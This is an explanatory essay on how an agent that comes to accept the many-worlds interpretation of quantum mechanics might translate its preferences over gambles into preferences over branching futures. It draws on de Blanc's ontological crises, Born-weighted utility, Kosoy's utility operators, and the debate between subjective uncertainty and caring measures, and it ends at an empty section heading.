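# Many-worlds branching as an ontological crisis for preferences over uncertain outcomes

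## Utility, ontological crises and the many-worlds picture

The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, also called the Everett interpretation, holds that every possible outcome of a quantum measurement occurs, each in its own branch of a single physical universe. The physicist Hugh Everett published it in 1957. Ordinary reasoning about risk assumes that only one outcome occurs. Someone who bets on a measurement expects either to win or to lose, and weighs the two by how likely they are. A believer in many worlds who makes the same bet is certain of both winning and losing, in different branches. Such a person formed their preferences for a world in which one outcome occurs and must now restate them for a world in which all of them do. Decision theorists and philosophers of physics disagree about how far the old preferences settle the new ones.

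The running example involves an agent, which in decision theory means anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person. The agent prefers $100 to $50 and $50 to $0. It can choose either a guaranteed $50 or a gamble that pays $100 if a measurement of an atom's spin gives "up" and nothing if it gives "down". Shortly before choosing, the agent becomes convinced that the many-worlds interpretation is true.

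### Rankings, gambles and utility

Decision theory starts from preferences and asks what makes them coherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) begins with two conditions. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent finds one at least as good as the other. They are transitive if an agent that finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, also finds C at least as good as A. When preferences over a finite set of options meet both conditions, we can assign each option a number so that preferred options always get higher numbers.

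Numbers of this kind form an ordinal utility function, which represents only the order of the agent's preferences. In the example, we can assign the three sums of money 0, 1 and 2, or equally well 0, 1 and 1,000. With such numbers, it makes no sense to ask whether the step from $0 to $50 is bigger than the step from $50 to $100, since equally correct assignments give different answers. The dollar amounts don't settle the question either, because $50 may not be halfway between $0 and $100 in what the agent cares about.

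This becomes a difficulty as soon as risk enters. A gamble, or lottery, is an option that yields exactly one of several outcomes, each with some probability. The example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* has three prizes: an even chance of $100, a 20% chance of $200 and a 30% chance of $300. The orthodox way to value a gamble is by its expected utility: multiply the utility of each prize by its probability, and add up the results. For prizes x₁ to xₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, that is

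EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

Expected utility requires cardinal utility, a scale on which the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes are meaningful. Ordinal numbers aren't enough to compare gambles, because we could assign the prizes different numbers in the same order and reverse which of two gambles has the higher expected utility.

Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed measuring how much more an agent values one outcome than another by looking at which gambles it accepts. Suppose an agent can choose between a sure $50 and a gamble that pays either $100 or $0. If the chance of winning the $100 is tiny, the agent keeps the $50, and if the $100 is nearly certain, the agent gambles. At some chance in between, the agent is indifferent, and that chance gives the position of $50 on the agent's scale of value, which runs from $0 to $100.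 The higher the chance, the closer $50 is to the top of the scale.

Only the zero and the unit of the utility scale remain arbitrary, as with temperature. Celsius and Fahrenheit assign different numbers to the freezing point of water and use degrees of different sizes, but an interval that is twice another in Celsius is also twice the other in Fahrenheit. If u represents an agent's preferences among gambles, then so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does.

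A ranking of sure outcomes doesn't determine the sizes of the gaps in utility between them. The cautious agent and the bold one both rank $100 above $50 and $50 above $0, and asking which of two sure sums they prefer would never distinguish them. (Some methods, such as Franz Alt's from 1936, build a cardinal scale without lotteries, but these also require more information from the agent than a ranking.) So an agent that keeps only its ranking of outcomes when it adopts a new picture of the world preserves much less of its preferences than one that also keeps its attitude to gambles.

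The procedure just described assumes that agents judge gambles by expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem replaces that assumption with four conditions on preferences: completeness, transitivity, Continuity and Independence. Continuity implies that an agent will risk any outcome, however bad, for a likely improvement if the chance of the bad outcome is small enough. Independence requires that if B is at least as good as A, then for any C, a lottery between B and C is at least as good as a lottery between A and C at the same odds. An agent's preferences among lotteries satisfy all four conditions if and only if the agent can be represented as maximising the expected value of some utility function, which is unique up to the choice of zero and unit. Continuity and Independence both have critics, and many people violate Independence in some well-known choices without seeming irrational.

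Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory takes the probabilities in a lottery as given. In 1954, Leonard Savage derived probabilities from preferences instead. In his theory, an agent chooses among acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. For example, going for a stroll without an umbrella yields a miserable wet walk if it rains and a very comfortable one if it does not. A sure outcome is an act that assigns the same outcome to every state. Savage showed that if preferences among acts satisfy his axioms, they determine both a utility function and a probability for each state, which measures the agent's confidence that this state is the actual one. The theory assumes that exactly one state is actual and that the probabilities describe the agent's ignorance of which one it is.

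### Ontological crises

Peter de Blanc, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, gave the usual formulation of the general problem of what an agent should do when an assumption of that kind turns out to be false (de Blanc, 2011). In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, an ontology is an agent's model of its environment, including the entities in it and the states it can be in. The agent uses the model to predict the results of its actions, and its utility function may assign numbers to the model's states. If the agent comes to believe that another model is more accurate, it can start predicting with the new model straight away. But its utility function is defined on the old model's states, and the new model has different ones, so the agent cannot assign a utility to anything it predicts. It cannot plan until it has translated its goal. An agent is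 in an ontological crisis when its goals refer to a world model that it has replaced.

De Blanc gives the example of an agent that models the world with classical physics and has the goal of keeping a certain region of space at a certain temperature. This goal is easy to specify in the classical model, which tracks the atoms whose movement determines the temperature. The agent then adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are neither clearly defined nor fundamental. The new model may not refer to them at all. Nobody has edited the agent's goal, but it can no longer work out which states of the world would satisfy that goal.

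Ordinary learning changes an agent's beliefs but not its utilities. An agent that finds out it is raining shifts its confidence among states already in its model. De Blanc distinguishes this uncertainty about which state the world is in, within a model, from uncertainty about which model is right. An ontological crisis arises when the agent changes its view of which model is right.

He wrote for people who build artificial agents and must specify their goals, and he sketched a method for mapping the states of a new model onto those of an old one. He also remarked that humans go through such crises. The entry on the term at the discussion forum LessWrong gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God and whose motives, which came from that worldview, suddenly no longer apply to anything.

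De Blanc considered avoiding the problem by giving the agent a goal that concerns only its own percepts, because the set of possible streams of sensory input stays the same when the model changes. He rejected this because the builders of an agent care about what it does to the world, and any signal it receives is only a proxy for that.

### One spin measurement

The change of model in the running example is the step from a world with single outcomes to a world of branches, and one measurement is enough to show what that involves. Electrons and silver atoms have spin, a property with the peculiarity that a measurement along any chosen direction gives one of just two results, "up" or "down". An atom's state may be one for which the result "up" is certain, or one for which "down" is certain. It may also be a superposition of the two, which physicists write as

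a|up⟩ + b|down⟩.

The numbers a and b are the amplitudes. They can be negative or complex, and the squares of their magnitudes, |a|² and |b|², add up to one. Under the Born rule, which Max Born published in 1926, a measurement gives "up" with probability |a|² and "down" with probability |b|². With amplitudes of 0.6 and 0.8, for instance, the probabilities are 0.36 and 0.64.

Experiments rule out the simple view that the atom was up or down all along and the superposition only expresses our ignorance. Suppose an experimenter prepares atoms that are "up" along a horizontal axis. Along the vertical axis, each is in a superposition of up and down with both amplitudes equal to 1/√2, so vertical measurements give "up" half the time. If half of these atoms had simply been vertical-up and the other half vertical-down, only about half would come out "up" in a horizontal measurement, because atoms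 of either sort have a one-half chance of doing so. In fact they all come out horizontal-up, because the two parts of the superposition reinforce each other for that result and cancel for horizontal-down. Blackshaw and Franklin point out in *Everettian Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* (2026) that this effect, called interference, is our empirical evidence that superpositions exist.

Textbooks give two rules for how a quantum state changes. Between measurements, it follows the Schrödinger equation, which is deterministic and linear. Linearity means that a superposition evolves into the superposition of what each of its terms would have become alone. On measurement, the state collapses to one of its terms, with the probability given by the Born rule, and the other terms disappear.

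The trouble is that a measuring device is itself a physical object, and the Schrödinger equation ought to apply to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophical Issues in Quantum Theory* sets out what follows. A good device that meets an atom in the state |up⟩ ends up reading "up", and one that meets an atom in the state |down⟩ ends up reading "down". By linearity, a device that meets the superposition must end up as part of

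a|up⟩|device reads "up"⟩ + b|down⟩|device reads "down"⟩.

Nothing in the equation selects one of the readings. If we include the agent and its payment, the state has one term in which the agent holds $100 and one in which it holds nothing. This is the measurement problem. John Bell concluded that either the quantum state is incomplete or the equation is wrong, and most interpretations take one of these options. Some add further facts to the state (or deny that it describes reality at all), and others change the dynamics so that collapse really happens.

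### Worlds without collapse

Everett instead dropped the collapse rule, kept the equation, and took the resulting sum as a literal description of the world. Each term describes a device with a definite reading and an agent with a definite amount of money. The atom's spin came out both up and down, and each result has an observer who saw it and remembers no other. On this view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2002), physics contains no fundamental randomness, since the quantum state of the universe at one time fixes its state at every other time.

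Each branch still has a branch weight, the squared magnitude of its amplitude, which is a number between 0 and 1. The encyclopedia's entry calls this the "measure of existence" and notes that nobody experiences it directly, so a person in a branch of very small weight feels just as real as anybody else. The weight's connection with chance is now unclear. The Born rule gave the probability that the agent would get $100 rather than $0, but now both outcomes occur, so there is no fact about which one it will get. The entry restores the link between weight and probability with a separate postulate, a counterpart of the old collapse rule. Other writers have tried to derive that link.

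There remains the question of why the terms of a sum deserve the name of worlds. A horizontal-up atom is also a sum of two terms along the vertical axis, and nobody speaks of two worlds there, since the terms still interfere. For large objects the answer that most Everettians give is decoherence. Air molecules and photons strike the device's pointer all the time and bounce off differently according to where it is. Within a very short time the surroundings carry a record of the pointer's position, so that the full state has the form

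a|up⟩|reads "up"⟩|E₁⟩ + b|down⟩|reads "down"⟩|E₂⟩,

where E₁ and E₂ are states of the environment with almost no overlap. To make the two terms interfere again, someone would have to undo the record in every molecule and photon. Short of that, each term evolves as if the other did not exist. One can compute the future of each separately and, for any quantity of interest, take the average of the results weighted by |a|² and |b|². A branch, then, is one of the nearly independent, roughly classical parts into which decoherence divides the quantum state.

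Wallace (2011), in *Decoherence and Ontology*, compares branches to tigers. Tigers are not among the basic posits of particle physics, but they are real because they are patterns in the behaviour of particles that we need to explain what happens in a forest. In his account, branches are patterns in the quantum state and are real for the same reason. How well the physics supports this in detail is still under study. Blackshaw and Franklin concede that the argument is heuristic for something as complicated as a cat in a box, and that an actual calculation is far out of reach.

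Branches, like other patterns, have blurred edges. Interference between them becomes negligible without ever reaching zero, and there is no precise moment when one branch becomes two. There is also no natural scale for dividing them. Laboratory experiments cause only a little of the branching. Radiation that mutates a cell causes some, and so does every chaotic process, such as the weather, because chaos continuously magnifies microscopic differences until they are large. We can divide the result finely or coarsely, as we can divide yesterday into many experiences or few, and according to Wallace the question of how many branches there are has no answer. But we can say that the branches in which tomorrow is sunny have a combined weight of 0.7, and a finer or coarser division leaves that figure practically unchanged. Opponents of weighing outcomes by the number of their branches object on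 these grounds, though Saunders (2022), in *Branch-counting in the Everett Interpretation of quantum mechanics*, defends a different counting rule that he thinks survives the objection.

### The agent's position

Many physicists do not accept the many-worlds interpretation. In 2025 the journal *Nature* surveyed researchers whose work involves quantum mechanics and received more than 1,100 responses. Scientific American's *Physicists Can't Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality* reported that 36% favoured the Copenhagen interpretation, the practical approach usually taught, and 17% favoured views on which the theory concerns only information or knowledge. Many worlds came next with 15%, ahead of Bohmian mechanics, in which particles have definite paths (7%), and theories in which collapse is a spontaneous physical event (4%). Only 24% of respondents thought their favoured interpretation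 was correct, as opposed to adequate or useful. Many worlds is therefore one of several interpretations that physicists take seriously. The problem about preferences concerns what an agent should want if it accepts many worlds, and it would be worth solving even for someone who thinks the agent is mistaken.

*Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse* (Greaves, 2003) describes the position of a recent convert to Everett's interpretation. The convert believes that people constantly split in two, and so cannot dismiss philosophers' discussions of such splitting as purely hypothetical. The convert used to weight possible results by their chances, has lost the reason for doing so, and cannot wait for a replacement before acting. Refusing to bet on spins would not avoid the problem, because much of the branching comes from chaos. A farmer who decides what to plant before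 a season of unsettled weather is, on this view, choosing what will happen in a great many branches at once.

The agent's concept of money carries over to the many-worlds model better than the concept of atoms carried over in de Blanc's example. Every branch in which the payment goes through contains ordinary banknotes, and within a branch the agent can rank $100, $50 and $0 as before. But the new model lacks the single outcome that the agent evaluated in the old one. Stating the goal in terms of percepts would not help here, because after the measurement there are two streams of percepts to evaluate, one with the money and one without.

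Suppose the experimenter prepares the atom so that "up" and "down" have equal weight. The plain $50 is still a sure outcome, which now means the agent receives it in every branch. The spin payment, formerly a gamble, is now a branching act, which leaves different outcomes in different branches. The agent receives $100 in branches with a combined weight of one half and nothing in the others. It knows what it thinks of $100 and of $0 and, if it had settled attitudes to risk, what it used to think of an even chance of one or the other, but it has never had to form an opinion about a future that contains both.

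## Translating preferences from single outcomes to branching futures

Before its conversion, the agent had preferences about outcomes, such as having $50, and about gambles that end in one of them. After the conversion, it needs preferences about quantum states of the form

|ψ⟩ = a₁|x₁⟩ + a₂|x₂⟩ + … + aₙ|xₙ⟩.

Here |x₁⟩ stands for everything in the branches where the agent receives outcome x₁, including the traces the result leaves in the surroundings, and likewise for the other terms. All n outcomes occur, and the branch weight of x₁ is |a₁|².

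Since the Schrödinger equation is deterministic, an agent that knows how the experimenter prepared the atom can work out which quantum state each of its options will produce. Deutsch (1999), in *Quantum Theory of Probability and Decisions*, points out that in classical physics an agent with such complete knowledge needs only a ranking of outcomes, because it can choose the option that leads to the best one. A believer in many worlds could also manage with only a ranking, if it covered whole quantum states. But the agent's old ranking of outcomes covers only the states in which every branch has the same outcome, so the translation problem is how to extend it to states whose branches have different outcomes.

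### Which old preferences still apply

The preference for $100 over $50 still applies, because the agent can compare a future with $100 in every branch to one with $50 in every branch, and nothing in the new physics gives it a reason to reverse its view. The comparison does take a small step, which is to treat $50 in every branch as equivalent to a single outcome of $50, even though the branches differ in other ways, such as whether it rains. Deutsch argues that a game with the same payoff whatever a measurement shows is worth exactly that payoff, because playing it amounts to performing the measurement, ignoring the result and collecting the payoff unconditionally. An agent that objected to branching itself would not accept this argument.

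The preference for a 50% chance of $100 over a sure $50 is harder to translate, because the agent no longer believes that measuring a spin can produce such a chance.

Some gambles are still gambles under many-worlds. *A decision-theoretic approach to dealing with uncertainty in quantum mechanics* (De Vos, de Cooman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes uncertainty about a system's state from uncertainty about what a measurement will show when the state is known. Believing in many worlds doesn't remove the first kind. Suppose the experimenter looks up the billionth digit of pi, prepares the atom as definitely "up" if the digit is even and definitely "down" if it is odd, and tells the agent only the rule. The agent will get $100 in every branch or nothing in every branch, and it doesn't know which. This is a gamble in the old sense, so the agent's old attitude to an even chance of $100 applies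 directly.

If the experimenter prepares an equal superposition instead, the agent knows the whole state in advance and both payments occur. The agent used to treat the bet on pi and the bet on the superposition alike, and it now has to decide whether to continue.

### Two tests of a translation

A translation is a rule that places every quantum state in the agent's new ranking. We can check a proposed translation against the old preferences with a weaker or a stronger test.

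A translation passes the weaker test if it preserves the agent's ranking of sure outcomes. If the agent preferred x to y, it must now prefer getting x in every branch to getting y in every branch.

The stronger test is agreement on gambles. Every branching act has a matching gamble, with the same outcomes and probabilities equal to their branch weights. A translation passes if it ranks any two branching acts the same way the agent used to rank their matching gambles. Before its conversion, the agent calculated probabilities with the Born rule, so it regarded each branching act as its matching gamble. If the translation passes, the conversion will never change how the agent chooses among such acts.

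A translation that agrees with the agent's old preferences on gambles also agrees with them on sure outcomes, because a sure outcome is a branching act with a single outcome of weight 1, and its matching gamble yields that outcome with probability 1. But a translation can agree on sure outcomes and disagree on gambles. Suppose the agent used to be indifferent between a sure $50 and a 40% chance of $100 with nothing otherwise. If $0 has utility 0 and $100 has utility 1, then $50 has utility 0.4. The table gives the value, under three possible translations, of an act that leaves $100 in branches with combined weight w and nothing in the others.

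| How the agent values the act | w = 0 | w = 0.3 | w = 0.5 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of utilities, each multiplied by its weight | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Utility of the worst branch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility of the best branch | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three rules agree on sure outcomes, which include the sure $50, valued at 0.4, and the columns for w = 0 and w = 1. But this agreement doesn't constrain how they value the gamble when w is between 0 and 1. The agent used to prefer the gamble to the $50 whenever the chance of winning was above 40%, and only the weighted sum preserves that preference. An agent that goes by the worst branch turns the gamble down at w = 0.5, and one that goes by the best branch accepts it at w = 0.3.

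### The Born-weighted translation

The weighted sum is the Born-weighted translation. For an act that leads to the state |ψ⟩ above, its formula is

V(ψ) = |a₁|²u(x₁) + |a₂|²u(x₂) + … + |aₙ|²u(xₙ),

where u is the agent's old utility function. If the agent used to maximise expected utility, this translation agrees on gambles, because it is the old formula with weights in place of probabilities. For such an agent it also gives the only ranking that agrees on gambles. Another translation could use different numbers, but it would have to put all the branching acts in the same order.

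This formula assumes that the agent was an expected-utility maximiser. Someone whose old preferences violated Independence can still carry over their attitude to every gamble, but they would need a different formula, because no weighted sum of utilities described their attitudes in the first place.

Deutsch values a quantum game by the same kind of sum, and so does Wallace's *Quantum Probability and Decision Theory, Revisited*. Both argue from further axioms that a rational agent must value games this way. The payoffs in their formulas are already utilities, not sums of money. Deutsch gets his scale by considering only players who are indifferent between two separate payoffs worth x₁ and x₂ and a single payoff worth x₁ + x₂. He notes that money does not generally satisfy this condition strictly.

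To apply the formula to dollars, we need the agent's utilities, which come from the gambles it accepts. The agent no longer believes in quantum gambles, but it can still consult its record of past choices or ask itself how it would bet on digits of pi.

### Utility as an operator

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, described a more general form of this idea in a comment on *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, an essay that applies a framework she helped to develop. In the decision theory she describes, the agent's utility function is a self-adjoint operator on the space of quantum states, and the agent maximises the operator's expectation.

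An operator of this kind is a linear rule that turns each state vector into another vector. For certain vectors, the eigenstates, the rule only multiplies the vector by a number, the eigenvalue. Self-adjoint operators have real eigenvalues, and their eigenstates are perpendicular when the eigenvalues differ. Physicists use self-adjoint operators to represent measurable quantities such as energy, with the eigenvalues as the possible results of a measurement. De Vos and colleagues recall the textbook result that, in a space with finitely many dimensions, a full set of perpendicular eigenstates and a real eigenvalue for each determine exactly one operator.

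To build a utility operator for the running example, we take as eigenstates the futures in which the agent receives the same sum in every branch, written |0⟩, |50⟩ and |100⟩. The eigenvalues are the utilities of those sums:

U = u($0)|0⟩⟨0| + u($50)|50⟩⟨50| + u($100)|100⟩⟨100|.

Each factor such as |50⟩⟨50| keeps the part of a state in which the agent has $50 and removes everything else.

Now let the spin payment lead to the state |ψ⟩ = a|100⟩ + b|0⟩. Applying the operator multiplies each term by its eigenvalue:

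U|ψ⟩ = u($100)a|100⟩ + u($0)b|0⟩.

The expectation, written ⟨ψ|U|ψ⟩, is the inner product of this vector with the original |ψ⟩. The products of |100⟩ with |0⟩ vanish because the two are perpendicular, which leaves

⟨ψ|U|ψ⟩ = |a|²u($100) + |b|²u($0).

Under the Born-weighted translation, with the utilities used above, the sure $50 is worth 0.4. If both amplitudes are 1/√2, the spin payment is worth 0.5, so the agent takes it. If the amplitude for "up" is 0.6 and the amplitude for "down" is 0.8, the spin payment is worth 0.36, so the agent takes the $50.

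The calculation treats each payment as a single state, but the agent holds $100 in an enormous number of physical states. We can let each term of the operator pick out all the states with a given payment. If the "up" branches divide into sunny ones of weight 0.3 and rainy ones of weight 0.2, the agent still counts $100 with a weight of 0.5. The value, like the total weight of each payment, doesn't depend on how finely we divide the branches.

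An expectation of this kind is linear in the weights. Moving a weight of 0.1 from $0 to $100 adds 0.1 to the value, whether the weight of $100 rises from 0 to 0.1 or from 0.9 to 1. Adopting the operator form therefore rules out preferences that attach special importance to having the money in at least one branch, or in all of them.

Linearity does not determine the eigenvalues. If the agent carries over only its ranking of sure outcomes, the eigenvalue for $50 can lie anywhere between those for $0 and $100, which we have set at 0 and 1. An eigenvalue of 0.7 fits the ranking as well as 0.4 does, but it makes the agent keep the $50 and decline the equal-weight spin payment. The agent's old attitude to gambles selects 0.4, and without it nothing in the quantum formalism would. De Vos and colleagues, whose postulates also give ⟨ψ|A|ψ⟩ as the reward from a measurement A, likewise assume that rewards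 are measured on a linear utility scale fixed beforehand.

We also have to choose the eigenstates. The states (|100⟩ + |0⟩)/√2 and (|100⟩ − |0⟩)/√2 both give equal weight to the two payments and differ only in a sign. They are perpendicular, so some self-adjoint operator has them as eigenstates with eigenvalues 1 and 0. An agent that maximised this operator's expectation would value a sure $100 and a sure $0 equally, at 0.5. We rule the operator out by requiring agreement with the original preferences on sure outcomes, since the mathematics alone gives no reason to avoid it.

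Kosoy sees an advantage in the operator form because an agent with a utility operator can evaluate the quantum state directly, without a rule for the probabilities of observations. In her view, the Copenhagen interpretation gives these probabilities, but they aren't enough for an agent whose utility depends on things it doesn't observe. Many worlds describes those unobserved things but, she argues, has no such rule of its own.

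She then remarks that this would leave an ontological crisis. An agent that did not start out knowing quantum mechanics would need a way to translate its values into an operator. In the running example, we wrote down |50⟩ as though we knew which vectors it covered. The agent would actually have to identify all the quantum states of the world in which it has $50, and nobody can list them. A person can manage without the list because banknotes look the same within a branch as they always did, but a designer can't rely on that when writing the operator into a machine.

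### De Blanc's map between models

De Blanc's method for translating goals between models would answer Kosoy's question if it worked here. De Blanc looks for a map φ that takes each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one. The value of a new state is then the average of the old utilities under that distribution. His program looks for φ and a second map in the opposite direction by searching for the pair that lets each model most accurately simulate the other's state transitions and sensor readings.

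His test case is an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then learns that there are five. In the best of ten runs, the program matched the two ends of the new corridor with the ends of the old one, and mapped the new middle position to the old second and third positions with probabilities of about one half each. The translated goal was still to stand at the right-hand end. If the old utilities of the second and third positions had been 0.2 and 0.6, the new middle position would have received about 0.4.

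The value of a new state is thus always an expectation. Suppose a map took the state a|100⟩ + b|0⟩ to "I have $100" with probability |a|² and to "I have nothing" with probability |b|². Composing this map with the old utility function would give the Born-weighted translation. The agent would value a future that contains both outcomes as if it were unsure which of two single-outcome futures it faced.

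Kosoy says that de Blanc's method doesn't apply because the quantum model is not a Markov decision process. In a Markov decision process, the world is in one definite state at each step, and that state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state. De Blanc's models are of this type and have a finite number of states, which the agent observes only through its sensors. He says that his method works only for a certain class of models. If we treated "vertical-up" and "vertical-down" as the states of an atom and gave each its own probabilities for later results, we would mispredict interference effects, such as horizontal-up atoms always coming out horizontal-up.

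If we instead treated the entire quantum state as the state of the model, we would have to extend de Blanc's method. There are infinitely many quantum states, and after a measurement the agent's sensors report "up" in some branches and "down" in others, whereas de Blanc's models produce one report at each step. His search also compares the probabilities that the two models give to sensor reports. A many-worlds model gives such probabilities only if we add the Born rule or a substitute, so even the extended method could not explain why the agent's map should use branch weights.

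Thomas Colthurst raised a more general objection in 2013. Composing the old utility function with a map from new states to old ones "type-checks", meaning that it accepts the right kind of input and returns a number, but the result may not be the utility function the agent wants. In his example, an agent thinks the world is a line with positions 0 to 9 and wants to be as far along it as possible. It then discovers that there are 100 positions, ten for each old one. If the map rounds each new position down to an old one, the agent becomes indifferent between positions 40 and 49 but cares a good deal about moving from 49 to 50. Presumably it would prefer a utility that rises smoothly.

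A map that returns probabilities can smooth out such jumps, as de Blanc's does for the middle of the corridor. But Colthurst's point holds even without the jumps, because many utility functions on the new model fit the old one equally well. To choose among them, an agent needs preferences about how to extend its preferences, such as a preference for smoothness or simplicity. These preferences would also have to cover, for example, how cautious to be about a newly discovered resource.

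The same objection applies to the Born-weighted translation. It assigns a number to a quantum state and matches the agent's old attitude to gambles. But on learning that every outcome occurs, the agent might still care about something that never came up while it believed in single outcomes, such as whether any of its future selves go without.

### Kosoy's alternative

Kosoy's own answer is to state an agent's goals from the start in terms of which computations the universe runs and what results computations have. Her framework, formal computational realism (formerly infra-Bayesian physicalism), treats these as the basic facts. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) gives the example of 7 × 9, which the universe computes if someone works it out on a calculator or lays out 63 objects in a seven-by-nine grid.

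An agent is a program that takes in observations and returns actions. A copy of the agent that has seen "up" exists if the universe runs the agent's program on that observation. The agent's utility depends only on such facts. These facts have the same form whatever the physics, so a new physical theory would not leave the agent's goals undefined.

The essay on which Kosoy commented applies this to quantum mechanics. It assumes that each measurable quantity on its own follows the Born rule, but assumes nothing about how the quantities are correlated. A construction called the bridge transform turns this partial description into beliefs about which computations the universe runs. Kosoy says that copies of the agent in different branches can coexist, but that the universe instantiates only some of the branches, according to a definite probability distribution. After the spin measurement, there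 could be one copy with $100 and another with nothing, or only one of the two.

An agent of this kind doesn't evaluate all gambles the same way as an agent that assumes the Born rule and collapse. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* compares the two agents' expected losses. Over a long series of decisions in which no early result is irreversible, the best policies by one agent's standard are close to the best by the other's. For a single measurement with lasting consequences, such as the spin payment, the expected losses can differ because the framework typically gives more weight to the favourable branches than the Born rule does.

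The version of the framework in that essay also requires that running more computations never make the universe worse for the agent, so adding a branch in which the agent gets nothing could not make the future worse. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes this requirement by changing the bridge transform, and Kosoy notes that the quantum results still need rechecking for the new version.

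The agent still has to translate its goals under this framework. The essay acknowledges that goals stated in more traditional terms can be hard to convert into goals about computations. For example, an agent that wants $100 would first have to work out which computations the universe runs when the agent has $100.

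## Uncertainty about outcomes or concern for every branch

The Born-weighted translation replaces the probabilities in the agent's formula for gambles with branch weights. A probability of one half used to measure how strongly the agent expected the $100. The agent is now certain that both outcomes occur, so it needs another account of what the one half measures.

Savage's probabilities measure an agent's ignorance of which state is actual, but an agent that knows the whole quantum state has no such ignorance. Greaves calls this the incoherence problem and separates it from the quantitative problem of why the probabilities should be those given by the Born rule.

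### Wondering which outcome one will see

Simon Saunders argued in 1998 that an agent can be uncertain even when it knows every physical fact. Greaves sets out his argument with an observer called Alice, who is about to measure a spin. After the measurement, one Alice sees "up" and another sees "down". Saunders concludes that the earlier Alice should expect to become exactly one of them, without knowing which, because he rejects the two alternatives. She should not expect nothing, as if she were about to die, because having two survivors is not death. Nor should she expect to become both, because the later Alices do not share a mind, and nobody knows what it would be like to anticipate seeing two incompatible results at once.

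This view, called subjective uncertainty, appealed to Wallace because it would leave decision theory unchanged. He argued in *Quantum Probability and Decision Theory, Revisited* that an agent choosing between quantum bets would, from its own viewpoint, be making an ordinary decision under uncertainty. In *Quantum Probability from Subjective Likelihood*, he adds that an agent could be uncertain in this way even with total knowledge of the quantum state and its dynamics. He also notes that some people regard the dispute as purely linguistic.

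Greaves shares Saunders's assumptions that facts about minds depend on physical facts and that a person's identity over time consists in causal and structural connections between earlier and later stages of a life. But she thinks these assumptions lead to the opposite conclusion. If a later Alice has the right connections to the earlier one and sees "up", then Alice will see "up". By the same reasoning, she will also see "down". Alice knows both of these things, so she has nothing to be uncertain about. She should expect with certainty to see "up" and expect with certainty to see "down", though not to see them together.

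Saunders could reply that Alice may be certain only of what all her later selves experience, and there is no fact about which result she will see. Greaves answers that people can be uncertain only about a fact they don't know. If an electron has no exact location, then "Where exactly is it?" is a bad question, and our failure to answer it is not uncertainty. "Which result will Alice see?" is also a bad question if it assumes she has a single successor. Defining uncertainty as giving some importance to each outcome when deciding doesn't help either. Believers in many worlds would then be uncertain by definition, but they could not cite their uncertainty as a reason for applying decision theory.

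In 2008 Saunders and Wallace proposed that, before the measurement, Alice can be uncertain which of two people she is. They drew on David Lewis's view that a person is a whole life, extended in time. According to *Everettian theory as pure wave mechanics plus a no-collapse probability postulate* (2019), they used Lewis's analogy of two roads that share a stretch before they diverge. On this view, there are two Alices even before the measurement, and their lives coincide up to that point.

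Peter Lewis and Paul Tappenden objected that before the split neither Alice can use "I" to refer only to herself, since the two share one body and one voice. Lu (2022), in *Personal Identity and Uncertainty in the Everett Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*, sets language aside and objects that there is no fact to be ignorant of. Before the split there is only one thought, and we can choose to assign it to the Alice who will see "up" or the one who will see "down". Supposing that there are two thoughts with identical content, one for each Alice, would supply the missing fact. But nothing physical would distinguish the two thoughts, which Lu considers incompatible with physicalism.

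More recently, Tappenden's *Set Theory and Many Worlds* (2023) offers a different defense of uncertainty before the split. Tappenden imagines an observer rolling a quantum die with six equally weighted results. The observer is certain that all six will occur but has a credence of one sixth in observing each. This requires each branch to have an objective probability of one sixth even though it is certain to exist. To explain this, Tappenden makes a substantial addition to the many-worlds picture by proposing that our universe is a set of universes and that branch weights measure its subsets.

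Even if Alice could be uncertain in one of these ways, it isn't clear that her choices should depend on it. Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, points out that people on their deathbeds can still make rational decisions about a future they won't experience, by considering what may happen to the people and things they care about. He imagines someone who must make a choice affecting a group of children, and who then learns that he will be reincarnated as one of them. He might start to favour that child, but rationality doesn't require him to. Likewise, if the agent cares about people in every branch, rationality doesn't require it to decide as though it would occupy only one.

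### Caring about every future self

Greaves concludes that decision theory can do without uncertainty. She starts from Derek Parfit's view that what matters in survival is that there will be later people with the right connections to oneself. An agent about to branch should therefore care about each of its successors as a future self. It still considers several successors, as it did when it thought only one would be real, but now it does so because it expects all of them to exist.

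The agent still has to weigh her successors' interests against one another. In Greaves's example, someone who hates olives must decide whether to sign a form before a spin measurement. If she signs, the experimenters will force-feed olives to her "up" successor and give chocolate to her "down" successor. If she doesn't, neither successor gets anything. Suppose the chocolate is worth 1, the olives −1 and getting nothing 0. Suppose also that "up" has weight 0.36 and "down" has weight 0.64. If she cares about her successors in proportion to their weights, signing is worth 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28, so she signs.

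On this reading, branch weights are a caring measure, which expresses how much the agent cares about each branch. The agent's bets reveal this measure just as they used to reveal its degrees of belief. Its successors in low-weight branches are fully real, but Greaves is willing to say that there is less of them.

The main objection is that a branch's weight seems to be the wrong sort of thing to determine how much we care about it. Price argues that we ordinarily ignore an unlikely disaster because we are confident its victim will never exist. In the many-worlds picture the victim does exist, in a low-weight branch, and is in real pain. Anyone defending a caring measure has to justify discounting that pain while granting that it is certain to occur. Price can't see how there being "less of" the victim would justify this, and he argues that an agent may reasonably have preferences about all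 the branches taken together.

### Measurement neutrality

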